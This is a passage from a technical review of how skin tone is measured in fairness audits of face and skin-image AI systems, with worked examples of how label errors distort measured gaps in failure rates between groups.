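The volunteers also reported their own Fitzpatrick type by choosing the description of sunburn and tanning that fitted them best. Type III was the most common among White volunteers and type VI among Black volunteers. Fitzpatrick type explained 48% of the variation in measured lightness. Race, with only two categories, explained 72%, and the two together explained 77%.

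Most of the link between Fitzpatrick type and skin tone came from differences between racial groups. The rank correlation was 0.51 across all volunteers but 0.23 within a racial group, so two Black volunteers with different Fitzpatrick types could easily have similar skin tones. This is a serious weakness in an audit that uses the scale to separate the effects of tone from those of race.

Race would be a much worse predictor in a sample that included Asian and Hispanic people, so the 72% does not justify using race in place of tone. The figure does, however, make bad measurements of tone dangerous. Howard and colleagues showed this by inventing face recognition scores that depended on age, gender and measured lightness, but not on race. They then used a standard statistical rule to choose which characteristics to keep in a model of the scores.

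Race had no effect on the scores. When lightness came from colorimeter readings, the rule kept lightness in the model in 97.2% of 1,000 trials and race in 16.5%, which is about how often it keeps an irrelevant characteristic by chance. When lightness came from the uncontrolled photographs, the rule kept lightness in only 29.2% of trials and race in 99.6%. Race predicted real skin tone better than the photographs did, so the effect of skin tone appeared in the model as an effect of race.

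### Adding hue

*Beyond Skin Tone* describes the colour in the image rather than the person's real skin, because that is what a vision system receives. It uses lightness (L*) and hue, the angle computed from b* and a*, and prefers L* to ITA because ITA and hue both contain b*. Dimming a picture evenly lowers a* and b* in the same proportion, so it leaves hue almost unchanged, but coloured light can still shift hue a great deal.

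They called skin light if its lightness (L*) was above 60 and dark otherwise, and yellow if its hue angle was above 55 degrees and red otherwise. They then measured two large face datasets, CelebAMask-HQ and FFHQ. Light red skin was the most common in both, at 47% of images in CelebAMask-HQ and 53% in FFHQ. Dark yellow skin made up only 6.3% and 4.7%. Two image generators trained on FFHQ produced nearly the same proportions. Someone who balanced these datasets by lightness alone could still leave out most people with yellower skin.

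Measuring hue also revealed a preference in Twitter's former photo-cropping program. The researchers stacked pairs of standardised portraits and recorded which face the program kept. After 22,500 comparisons, they estimated a 61% preference for lighter skin over darker and a 58% preference for redder skin over yellower. The portraits showed different people, so other features that vary with hue may have contributed.

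Their results for face recognition are weaker. The program ArcFace was right for 92.6% of pairs of photographs with dark red skin and 96.8% with dark yellow skin. A light-to-dark scale would not show this difference. But the published percentages correspond to 12 errors in 161 pairs and 4 in 124, so chance could easily explain it. Another program, Dlib, did slightly worse on dark yellow skin than on dark red.

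The strongest evidence for measuring hue comes from a study of smile detection, which used an image generator to make the skin in 30,000 portraits lighter, darker, redder or yellower. The same people appeared in every version, so differences between faces could not explain a change in the results. The table gives the percentage of portraits that Microsoft's classifier got right.

| Version of the portraits | People smiling | People not smiling |
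|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt by the generator, skin unchanged | 97.3 | 80.8 |
| Lighter | 98.1 | 76.4 |
| Darker | 95.6 | 86.1 |
| Redder | 99.0 | 69.8 |
| Yellower | 95.2 | 87.2 |

Redder skin made the classifier detect smiles that were not there, and yellower skin made it miss more real ones. Amazon's classifier changed in the same directions. An audit based only on lightness would have found a smaller effect and missed the largest one. However, the sizes of the hue and lightness changes cannot be compared, and the generator sometimes altered other details, such as the background or the person's gaze. If it also altered the mouth slightly when it reddened the skin, part of the effect would not be due to colour.

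In gender classification, by contrast, changing the hue made little difference, but lighter skin made Amazon's classifier misclassify more men as women, lowering its accuracy on men from 94.8% to 90.7%. Whether an auditor needs hue therefore depends on the task, and this is hard to know before measuring hue.

### SkinToneNet

The fixed formulas use only the skin pixels in a photograph. *Skin Tone in the Wild* also introduced SkinToneNet, a neural network that predicts one of the ten Monk shades from the whole face image. The researchers trained it on their own dataset, in which one rater supplied most of the labels.

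Weighted off-by-one accuracy was 90.1% when the network was given the whole image and 75.6% when it was given only the skin. This measure takes the share of images within one shade of the label, calculated separately for each shade, and gives the rarest shades the most weight. A shade with 100 images counts ten times as much as one with 1,000. Without the weighting, SkinToneNet was within one shade for 87% of the images and exactly right for 43%.

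The surroundings probably help the network estimate the lighting, as they help people. A face that looks dark next to a bright white collar is more likely to have dark skin than one that looks dark in a picture where everything is dim.

Accuracy looked much higher when photographs of the same person appeared in both the training and test sets. The dataset has about 12 photographs per person, all with the same label, so a network can score well by learning which label goes with each person. To measure this effect, the researchers trained the network with and without such overlap. They also tested both versions on 100 people, ten per shade, whose photographs they had kept out of training.

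| Training and test sets | Tested on | Exact, average of all shades | Within one shade, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share people | Usual test set | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| Share people | 100 people kept out | 35.6% | 54.1% |
| No shared people | Usual test set | 44.9% | 90.1% |
| No shared people | 100 people kept out | 40.0% | 85.1% |

The fall in accuracy from 90.5% to 35.6% means that the first version had mostly learned to recognise individuals rather than skin tone. Reported accuracies for earlier classifiers were as high as 99%, and the researchers suspect that some of those classifiers had the same flaw.

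Putting different people in the training and test sets may not remove every shortcut. The images came from several existing collections, each with its own cameras and backgrounds. CASIA Face Africa supplied many of the darkest-skinned people, while two other collections mostly supplied shades 3 and 4. A network could therefore narrow down the shade by recognising a collection's style, without using the skin. Maps of which pixels influenced SkinToneNet mainly highlighted the face and nearby skin, which is some evidence against this. A better test would leave a whole collection out of training and test the network on it.

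SkinToneNet performed worse on outside datasets. It was within one shade for 86% of the images in Google's MST-E, 71% in the second version of Casual Conversations and 70% in *FACET*. Random guessing would score 28%, but a program that always chose shade 4 might do far better on *FACET*, where that shade is very common. Some of the drop may come from raters using the scale differently.

The researchers then ran SkinToneNet on collections used to train and test face software, including CelebA and VGGFace2. The predicted shades leaned towards light skin, and none of the collections had many people at shades 6 to 10. Collections built for fairness testing had a reasonable share of shades 3 to 5 but were also short of darker skin. CelebA was one of the sources for SkinToneNet's training images, so its result is not fully independent. But *Beyond Skin Tone*, which measured pixels, also found that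 74% of the faces in CelebAMask-HQ, a subset of CelebA, had light skin. Because the two methods make different kinds of mistakes, their agreement makes the imbalance more credible. The exact share at each shade is much less certain, because the network's predicted shade is wrong more often than right.

### Learning the raters' bias

SkinToneNet matched human labels about as often as people matched one another, but that does not show that its own labels are correct. Suppose two people have the same measured skin tone, and raters give the White person a 4 and the Black person a 6, much as they did in Cook and colleagues' photograph study. A classifier that ignored race would predict 5 for both and match neither label. One that had learned to use features associated with race could predict 4 and 6, and would then score better both in training and on any test that uses labels from the same raters.

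Telling raters to ignore race, as the protocol for *Skin Tone in the Wild* did, may reduce bias in the labels. Removing race from a classifier's inputs does not prevent this bias, because the classifier can still use racial cues in the image of the face. Maps of the influential pixels cannot rule it out either, because they would highlight the face whether the network relied on skin colour or on the shape of the nose or lips.

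*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) provides good evidence of this kind of copying in a model trained for a related task, recognising features of skin disease. Among images of the same disease, the odds that people had marked redness were about six times lower on dark skin than on light skin. The researchers never gave the model anyone's skin type, but on new images its odds of reporting redness were still four times lower on dark skin. The pattern was somewhat weaker in the model's output, perhaps because the model gave probabilities where people had answered yes or no.

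A trained classifier can repeat such a bias across millions of images. It also gives an image the same label every time, so an auditor loses the disagreement between raters that might have exposed a doubtful label. If the aim is to measure perceived tone, the classifier is supposed to copy people's judgements, but a network trained mostly on one rater's labels copies that rater's perception rather than society's.

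Researchers who want measured tone can instead train software on instrument readings. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* did this with magnified pictures of skin. The software's ITA values closely matched the colorimeter's, but its Fitzpatrick types agreed slightly less well than human raters' did. The images show no faces, so the software has few clues to race other than the skin itself.

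The same approach would be riskier with whole faces. Race explained 72% of the variation in measured lightness among Howard and colleagues' volunteers, so a network could reduce its average error by using race to estimate skin tone whenever the lighting was ambiguous. It would then tend to be wrong about people who were unusually light or dark for their group, even if every training label was accurate. Auditors can check for this by comparing the network's errors across races among people with the same instrument reading.

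### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model can answer questions about images, so an auditor can ask it for a person's skin tone without training a classifier. Lu (2025), in *TrueSkin*, tested five open models on 7,299 images that six people had sorted into six tones, from pale to dark. Lu kept an image only if at least four of the six people agreed on its tone.

The models matched the consensus for 40% to 49% of the images and tended to choose tones that were too light. ITA computed from the pixels matched it for 25%, and a classifier that Lu trained on the dataset matched it for 74%. The rule for keeping images means that the average person matched the consensus at least 67% of the time. People therefore did much better than the models, although they had an advantage because their own answers decided the consensus.

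About three quarters of the images came from an image generator, so most of the dataset has no real skin tone to check the labels against. The classifier was also trained on similar images from the same generator. When Lu tested it on a dermatology dataset with Fitzpatrick labels, its exact accuracy fell to 31%, partly because its categories differ from the Fitzpatrick ones.

Lu's method of collecting the models' answers may also have lowered their scores. The models had to describe the skin in one word, which Lu then converted to a tone. Lu counted "beige" and "yellow" as medium. "Caucasian" counted as light, which turns a judgement of race into a skin tone label. However, the models were similarly accurate when given the six labels to choose from, so the choice of words cannot be the main reason for their mistakes.

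*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) compared three commercial models with people as raters of skin tone. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite the Monk orbs beside images from MST-E, and ran each model three times. Visitors to university buildings in Munich rated samples of the same images in an online survey, which 60 of about 210 people finished. GPT-5 mini came closest to the reference labels, and the researchers named it the best-performing annotator.

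That result is promising, but the people in Munich were volunteers, not trained raters like Google's. MST-E has also been public since 2023, so its images or labels may have been in a model's training data. And as with Google's raters, agreement with Monk's labels does not rule out a shared bias about race.

Maurya and colleagues then used GPT-5 mini as the only rater of 2,515 portraits from three image generators. The prompts named 210 occupations and described each person as coming from a high-income or a low-income family. All three generators gave people from high-income families lighter skin. Asking for a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup reduced the difference only modestly.

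Some of that difference could come from the rater. If GPT-5 mini associates wealth with light skin, it might rate the same face as lighter when the person wears a suit than when they wear a worn work jacket. The prompts did not control clothing. The researchers could test this by cropping the portraits to the face and rating them again, or by showing the same face with both sets of clothes.

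## How label errors change the result of an audit

Raters and software both put some people in the wrong skin tone group. The effect on an audit depends on whether these mistakes are related to the tested system's failures. Label error is non-differential if, among people of the same true tone, the system fails equally often on those with right and wrong labels. It is differential if the failure rates differ, for example because poor light causes errors by both the raters and the system.

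### Random errors shrink the gap

Let $e_L$ be a system's true failure rate on lighter-skinned people and $e_D$ its rate on darker-skinned people. Let $p$ be the share of "dark" labels that are right and $q$ the share of "light" labels that are right. Each labelled group is then a mixture of the two true groups:

$$\text{rate for "dark"} = p\,e_D + (1-p)\,e_L \qquad \text{rate for "light"} = q\,e_L + (1-q)\,e_D$$

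Subtracting one from the other gives the gap that the auditor observes:

$$\text{observed gap} = (p+q-1)\,(e_D-e_L)$$

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, proved an equivalent result for group labels of any kind. The factor in the first bracket is 1 if every label is right, so the auditor measures the true gap, and 0 if raters assign labels at random, so the measured gap disappears.

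Suppose the system fails on 5% of lighter-skinned people and 15% of darker-skinned people, a gap of 10 points. Raters label 10% of the lighter-skinned people dark and 20% of the darker-skinned people light. The table shows the result for two tests of 1,000 people.

| | 500 darker-skinned people | 100 darker-skinned people |
|---|---|---|
| "Dark" labels that are right | 400 of 450 (89%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |
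| "Light" labels that are right | 450 of 550 (82%) | 810 of 830 (98%) |
| Failure rate for "dark" | 13.9% | 9.7% |
| Failure rate for "light" | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Observed gap | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |

The raters are equally careful in both tests, but the gap shrinks more in the second because they wrongly label 90 of the 900 lighter-skinned people "dark" and correctly label only 80 people "dark". Most photograph collections contain few dark-skinned people, so raters who did well on a sample with an even spread of skin tones can still produce a "dark" group made up mostly of lighter-skinned people.

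A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. In the test with 100 darker-skinned people, the gap would be about 2.7 standard errors from zero with correct labels, well past the usual threshold of 1.96. With the raters' labels, it would be about 1.9, so the auditor would miss the threshold about half the time. The auditor would need roughly twice as many photographs to make up for this.

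Label errors had a similar effect in a study of lending, where auditors often have to guess applicants' race from surnames and addresses. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), which simulated the surnames, the approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the rate for White applicants. The usual methods of guessing race all gave a ratio closer to 100%, mostly because they overestimated the approval rate for Black applicants.

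The formula assumes that people with wrong labels are typical of their true group. With skin tone they usually aren't, because raters mostly err by a single shade, and an error that small only moves people into the wrong group if they are near the border. Suppose a test has 250 people at each of four shades, with failure rates of 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%, and the border falls between the second and third shades. The true gap between the two groups is 8 points. If raters put 20% of the people at each middle shade on the wrong side, 90% of the labels in each group are right, and the formula predicts a gap of 6.4 points. The auditor would measure 7.2 points, because the misplaced people are not very different from the group they were put in. Dividing 7.2 by the formula's factor of 0.8 would give 9 points, which is larger than the true gap.

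### Errors linked to the system's failures

Differential error can make an audit show a gap in failure rates between skin tone groups where none exists. Suppose 1,000 people all have the same skin tone, and 300 of them were photographed in poor light. The system fails on 20% of the poorly lit photographs and 5% of the rest. Raters label 50% of the people in the poorly lit photographs as dark-skinned, and 10% of the others.

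The group labelled dark then has 150 poorly lit people and 70 others, and the system is expected to fail on 33.5 of these 220, or 15.2%. The group labelled light has 150 poorly lit people and 630 others, and the system is expected to fail on 61.5 of these 780, or 7.9%. An auditor would report that the system fails almost twice as often on darker skin, although everyone's skin is the same. Adding raters would not correct this error if they all saw the same dim photographs.

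Label errors can also hide much of a real gap. Suppose a test has 800 lighter-skinned and 200 darker-skinned people, and a flash causes glare on the faces of 100 of the darker-skinned people. The system fails on 30% of the faces with glare and 5% of all others, so the true failure rates are 17.5% for darker skin and 5% for lighter skin. Glare also makes skin look paler, and raters label 60 of those 100 people light. The observed rates are then 12.1% and 6.7%, which reduces the gap from 12.5 points to 5.4. The formula for random errors would predict a gap of 11.6 points, since all the "dark" labels and 93% of the "light" ones are right. The actual gap is smaller because the mislabeled people all have glare on their faces, and the system fails on those faces most often.

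Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, describe the same problem in lending. In one example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Group A makes up 70 of the 100 people in the rich neighbourhood and 30 of the 100 in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. An auditor who guesses people's group from their neighbourhood would find rates of 100% and 0%. In another example, the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 46.

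In real mortgage data, guessing race from location generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on how confident a guess had to be to count. The credit study found the opposite. Since the error can go in either direction, an auditor cannot assume that the true gap is at least as large as the observed one.

### When the labels absorb race

If raters see Black people's skin as darker than it measures, as in Cook and colleagues' photograph study, an auditor can blame skin colour for a gap in error rates that has another cause. Suppose 200 Black and 200 White people have the same measured skin tone. A face detector misses 12% of the Black people and 4% of the White people because its developers trained it on too few hairstyles. Raters label the skin of 80% of the Black people and 20% of the White people as dark.

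The group labelled dark then has 160 Black and 40 White people. The detector misses 10.4% of this group and 5.6% of the group labelled light. The auditor finds a gap of 4.8 points and may recommend better exposure for dark skin, which would not help. If the labels followed race exactly, the full 8-point gap would appear to be due to skin colour.

These labels may be correct if the auditor wants to measure perceived tone, and the detector does fail more often on people whom others see as dark. But the conclusion about the cause would still be wrong.

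### Merging and splitting groups

When an audit merges neighbouring categories, errors between them no longer affect its result, which is one reason Buolamwini and Gebru reported two groups instead of six. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, merged only Fitzpatrick types III and IV, because their three non-expert raters rarely all agreed on which was which. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) merged the six types into three pairs.

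Merging two skin type categories can hide a high failure rate in the smaller one. If a system fails on 12 of 200 people with type V skin (6%) and 4 of 20 with type VI (20%), the merged rate is 7.3%. But the 20% is based on only four failures, and the true rate for type VI could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

Merging skin tone groups can also affect training. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, King (2025) trained models to tell benign from malignant skin lesions. Models trained for a particular pair of Fitzpatrick types generally did better than one trained on a balanced mixture of types, and merging types I to IV into a single group could make performance worse.

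In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) tested four neural networks on two collections of lesion photographs, using skin tone computed from the pixels. Every gap between skin tone groups grew when they used six groups instead of three. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score.

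| Gap between groups in | Three groups | Six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Share of malignant lesions detected | 20.9 | 28.6 |
| Share of benign lesions wrongly flagged | 13.6 | 21.8 |
| F1 | 7.5 | 29.1 |

Paxton and colleagues argue that broad groups average out real differences. That is plausible, but a larger gap with six groups than with three is weak evidence for it. If the six groups came from splitting the three, the gap between the best and worst groups could not have shrunk, because the accuracy of each larger group is an average of the accuracies of its parts.

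Chance also widens the gap. Suppose a network is right about 80% of the images in every group. With three groups of 200 images, the best and worst groups will differ by about 5 points on average by chance. With six groups of 100, they will differ by about 10. That 5-point increase is close to the 6.1-point growth in the accuracy gap. With 2,000 test images instead of 600, chance would add about 3 points. Small groups alone might therefore explain between half and nearly all of the growth in the accuracy gap, depending on how many images each group had.

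The jump in F1 comes mainly from one collection, HAM10000, where the gap grew by 33 to 42 points. Paxton and colleagues suspect that some groups had too few images or lacked one kind of lesion. Their figures support this, because the overall F1 scores for that collection match the average of the scores for benign and malignant lesions. If a group has no malignant lesions, a single false alarm makes its malignant score zero, so its average cannot exceed 50%. One such group could account for most of the jump even if the network worked equally well on everyone.

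### How many people each group needs

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that every common summary of differences between groups tends to be too large, especially when there are many small groups. If a detector finds 80% of people at every Monk shade and an auditor tests it on 50 people per shade, the highest and lowest measured detection rates among the ten shades will differ by about 17 points on average. Choosing which two groups to compare before seeing the results avoids this problem, because chance is then as likely to raise the measured gap as to lower it.

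For an auditor who wants a summary of all the groups, Lum and colleagues recommend the variance of their results, with a correction for chance:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{observed variance} - \text{average sampling variance}$$

In the detector example, each group has a sampling variance of 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032. The observed variance will average 0.0032 too, so the correction brings it to about zero.

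Calculating the uncertainty requires another correction. Analysts often use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the result, but this resampling adds its own chance variation. In simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, the usual 95% intervals never contained the true value, even with the correction above. Intervals that also corrected for this added variation contained it more than 99% of the time. In a test on census data, an income classifier's detection rate appeared to differ by race and age under the ordinary method, but the fully corrected intervals included zero.

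Dark-skinned people are often the smallest group. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) found that only about 2% of the faces in AffectNet, a facial expression dataset, had dark skin. They also warn that grouping faces by ITA may miss disparities that appear when faces are grouped by lightness and hue. With so few dark-skinned faces, the choice of measure can matter a lot, because moving a few faces into or out of the group changes its result.

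Agarwal and Bhrany (2026), in *Envisage*, tested software that shows patients how nose surgery might change their face. Only four of their 211 patients were at Monk shade 7, the darkest group they reported, and they acknowledge that this is too few to support a claim. They estimate that 25 to 40 people per group at shades 7 to 10 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 on their quality score, which runs from 0 to 1.

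This estimate looks too low. The reported confidence interval for all 211 patients implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require about 70 people in the darker group even if the comparison group were very large, or about 140 in each of two equal groups. With four people in the darker group, the difference would have to be about 0.2 to have the same chance of being detected.

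### Errors in the answer key

An audit also needs an answer key, which records what the system should have found in each image. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, studied errors in the answer key instead of the group labels. They kept a trained model fixed and reversed a random share of the correct answers in the test data. They then measured the change in calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On an income prediction task, reversing 10% of the answers changed the calibration error by at least 20%. On every task, the percentage change was larger for the smallest demographic group than for the largest. Their data were tables and text, but the arithmetic also applies to images.

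If the true failure rates are 5% and 15% and a random 10% of the answers are wrong in both groups, the auditor will see rates of 14% and 22%. The gap falls from 10 points to 8, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.6. If the errors occur only in the darker-skinned group, the rates become 5% and 22%, and the gap grows to 17 points.

Some evidence suggests that answer keys depend on skin tone. In SkinCon, the skin disease dataset that *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* examined, people marked redness far less often on dark skin (odds ratio 0.17), but marked darkened patches (6.2) and pale patches (4.5) more often. Small bumps and scaling, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

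Suppose redness is present in half the images in both groups, and raters mark all of it on light skin. An odds ratio of 0.17 then means that they mark it in only about 15 of 100 images of dark skin. A system that correctly finds redness in 50 of those 100 images would appear to make 35 false alarms, while a system that missed the same 35 cases as the raters would get a perfect score. An auditor who relied on these labels would therefore prefer the worse system and consider it fair.

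The example assumes that raters overlooked redness, which the researchers could not confirm. If raters had overlooked it, dermatologists' written descriptions should have mentioned redness more often for dark skin than for light skin among the images not marked as showing it. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.81, so the test was largely inconclusive. The dermatologists also worked from the same photographs and may have missed the same signs. The main analysis had only 242 images of dark skin. Three automatic methods for finding wrong labels did worse than guessing from the disease alone, perhaps because they relied on a model that had learned the same omissions.

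Reference labels for face detection are simpler, but they can have a similar flaw. If the people who draw boxes around faces overlook someone in shadow, the test doesn't count that face, and missing it doesn't lower the detector's score.

### Measuring a subsample

An auditor who knows the true tone of some of the people can estimate $p$ and $q$ and divide the observed gap by $p+q-1$. In the test with 100 darker-skinned people, dividing the observed gap of 4.5 points by 0.45 gives the true gap of 10 points. The true tone could come from an instrument or, for perceived tone, from a much larger panel of raters.

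The precision of the corrected gap depends heavily on which people the auditor measures. If the auditor measures 200 of the 1,000 people at random, only about 34 will have "dark" labels, and the estimate of $p$ will be imprecise. The corrected gap could then be from about 7 to 16 points, even without counting the uncertainty in the observed gap. Measuring 100 people with "dark" labels and 100 with "light" ones narrows the range to about 8 to 13 points. Choosing people by label is valid because $p$ and $q$ are defined separately for each label.

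An auditor shouldn't take the values of $p$ and $q$ from a dataset with a different mix of people. In the test with equal groups, the same raters had a factor of 0.71, and dividing 4.5 by that gives only 6.3. The rates at which raters mislabel lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people are more likely to stay the same across datasets, and the auditor can combine those rates with the new mix to calculate $p$ and $q$.

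The correction also assumes non-differential error. In the glare example, it would raise the observed gap from 5.4 points to 5.8, but the true gap is 12.5. The auditor could avoid this problem by calculating the failure rates from the measured people alone, but there may be too few of them for a precise estimate.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents a method for getting more precise audit estimates from a small labelled sample. It handles missing correct answers, not missing skin tones. The method learns from the labelled cases how the correct answer depends on the system's output and other information, then fills in the answers for a much larger unlabelled set. In two medical audits, it cut the variance of the estimates by about half, roughly as much as doubling the labelled sample would. The estimates remain valid in large samples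 even if the model that fills in the answers is imperfect, but the labelled cases must be a random sample. A similar method could fill in missing skin tones, though it would need its own proof.

### Keeping every rating

An auditor who has every rating, not just the median or the most common one, can use the disagreement between raters to correct the measured gap between skin tone groups, but the result depends on the correction method.

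Suppose 100 photographs each have four "dark" ratings out of five, and another 100 each have one. Assume that these shares are calibrated, so 80% of the people in the mostly dark-rated photographs are darker-skinned, and 20% of the people in the others are. The table shows the gap in failure rates, in percentage points, that three methods would give in two situations. In the tone column, the system fails on 15% of darker-skinned people and 5% of lighter-skinned people. In the lighting column, the mostly dark-rated photographs are dim, and the system fails on 15% of them and 5% of the others, regardless of skin tone.

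| Method | Failures depend on tone | Failures depend on lighting |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 10 | 6 |
| Majority label | 6 | 10 |
| Weighting by share | 3.6 | 6 |
| Regression on share | 10 | 16.7 |

Weighting counts each person in the photographs that most raters labeled dark as 0.8 of a darker-skinned person and 0.2 of a lighter-skinned one. Chen and colleagues proposed this method and proved that it is accurate when, among people with the same ratings, failure is unrelated to true skin tone. The lighting column meets this condition. When skin tone affects failure, weighting can shrink the measured gap even more than the majority label does.

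Regression estimates how fast the failure rate rises with the share of "dark" ratings. With only two shares, it divides the difference in failure rates by the difference in shares. In the tone column, that is 6 points divided by 0.6, or 10 points. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) explains why this works. The shares must be calibrated, and they must add no information about failure once a person's true tone is known, a condition that lighting violates.

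Kurbucz also found that replacing probabilities with a single label can make a wrong answer look precise. In one simulation, the interval based on single labels was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time.

Ratings alone cannot show which column of the table applies. Failure rates of 13% and 7% in the two sets of photographs could come from a 10-point gap caused by tone or a 3.6-point gap caused by lighting. The share of raters who choose "dark" may also be poorly calibrated. If all the raters see Black people's skin as darker than it is, a person whom all five rate "dark" may not have a dark measured tone. Auditors can test the calibration by measuring skin tone in a subsample, and a record of the lighting can help them choose between weighting and regression.

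### Bounds instead of a single answer

An auditor who doesn't want to make these assumptions can report the full range of gaps that fit the data. In the example with failure rates of 13% and 7%, there are 20 failures among 100 darker-skinned and 100 lighter-skinned people. Those failures could all have involved darker-skinned people, or all lighter-skinned people, so the gap could be anything from 20 percentage points against darker-skinned people to 20 points against lighter-skinned people.

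If the auditor also assumes that the system never does better on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people with the same ratings, the range for the gap narrows to 3.6 to 20 points. The auditor can then conclude that a gap exists without knowing its exact size. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) gives methods for calculating such ranges when one dataset contains the outcomes and another contains the group labels.

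In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) let the auditor specify how wrong the group probabilities might be. They show that the error in a weighted failure rate depends mainly on two quantities: the average error in the probabilities among the system's failures and the average error among its successes. Based on the ratings in the tone column of the table above, 59% of the failures involved darker-skinned people, but the true figure is 75%, which is why weighting finds too small a gap. The auditor would not know the 75%, but could try a range of plausible errors and report the resulting range of gaps, which is only as credible as the range of errors chosen. Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to an algorithm that guides osteoporosis treatment, using race guessed from names and addresses.

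### Skin tone as a continuous variable

An auditor can estimate how the failure rate changes along the whole range of skin tones instead of dividing people into groups. This avoids an arbitrary border, and a label that is off by one shade moves a person slightly along the range rather than into another group.

Random label errors make the failure rate appear to change less with skin tone than it does. In the simplest case, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the labels. If failures rise by 1 percentage point per shade and the labels have a reliability of 0.8, the auditor will find a rise of about 0.8 points per shade. Dividing the estimated slope by the reliability corrects this, provided that the errors are random and the reliability was measured on people with a similar spread of skin tones to those in the audit.

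A straight line can also miss real changes in performance. Paxton and colleagues fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, and found that their networks' performance rose and fell along the range of skin tones. Some of these rises and falls may be due to chance. A continuous scale also does not make up for a lack of people with darker skin, because the darker end of the curve depends on few images and is largely extrapolated from lighter skin.

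Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, start with continuous tone and let the data choose the groups. For two groups, their method picks the border that maximises

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,d^2$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people in one group and $d$ is the difference in outcomes between the groups. In two face collections, CelebA and FFHQ, this revealed more detailed patterns than standard groups did, and the patterns for a given model were similar in both collections.

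An auditor who chooses the border to make the groups look different will find some difference even in random data, so the chosen groups should be tested on new images. The formula can also give a moderate problem in a large group a higher score than a severe problem in a small one. A 10-point difference between two halves scores 25, while a 15-point difference between 10% of people and the rest scores about 20. If the severe failures are confined to the few people with the darkest skin, the method may draw the border somewhere else.

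### Modelling tone with race and image quality

When lighting or race affects both the labels and the failures, an auditor can compare people photographed in the same lighting or people of the same race. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with one skin tone, the system fails on 20% of the poorly lit people and 5% of the others, whichever label they received. The false gap disappears once the auditor separates the poorly lit photographs from the others. In the hairstyle example, the detector misses 12% of the Black people and 4% of the White people in both the "dark" and "light" groups. A regression that includes tone, race and lighting makes these comparisons at once.

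When an auditor adjusts for image quality, the brightness of the room or of a grey card is a safer measure than the brightness of the face, because it does not depend on the person's skin. If a camera underexposes dark skin and the system then fails on the dark image, the brightness of the face is part of how skin colour causes the failure, so adjusting for it would hide the harm that the audit should detect.

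When skin tone labels are poor, adjusting for race can make the effect of skin tone look like an effect of race, as happened in Howard and colleagues' simulation. If the effect of skin tone disappears after the adjustment, the reason may therefore be only that the labels were poor. Measuring the skin tone of some of the people would help to distinguish this from a true absence of effect.

The test also needs people of each race with a wide range of skin tones, photographed under similar conditions. The parliamentary portraits in "Gender Shades" don't meet this requirement, because only the 110 or so people whose skin group was unusual for their continent could help a model separate skin tone from continent.
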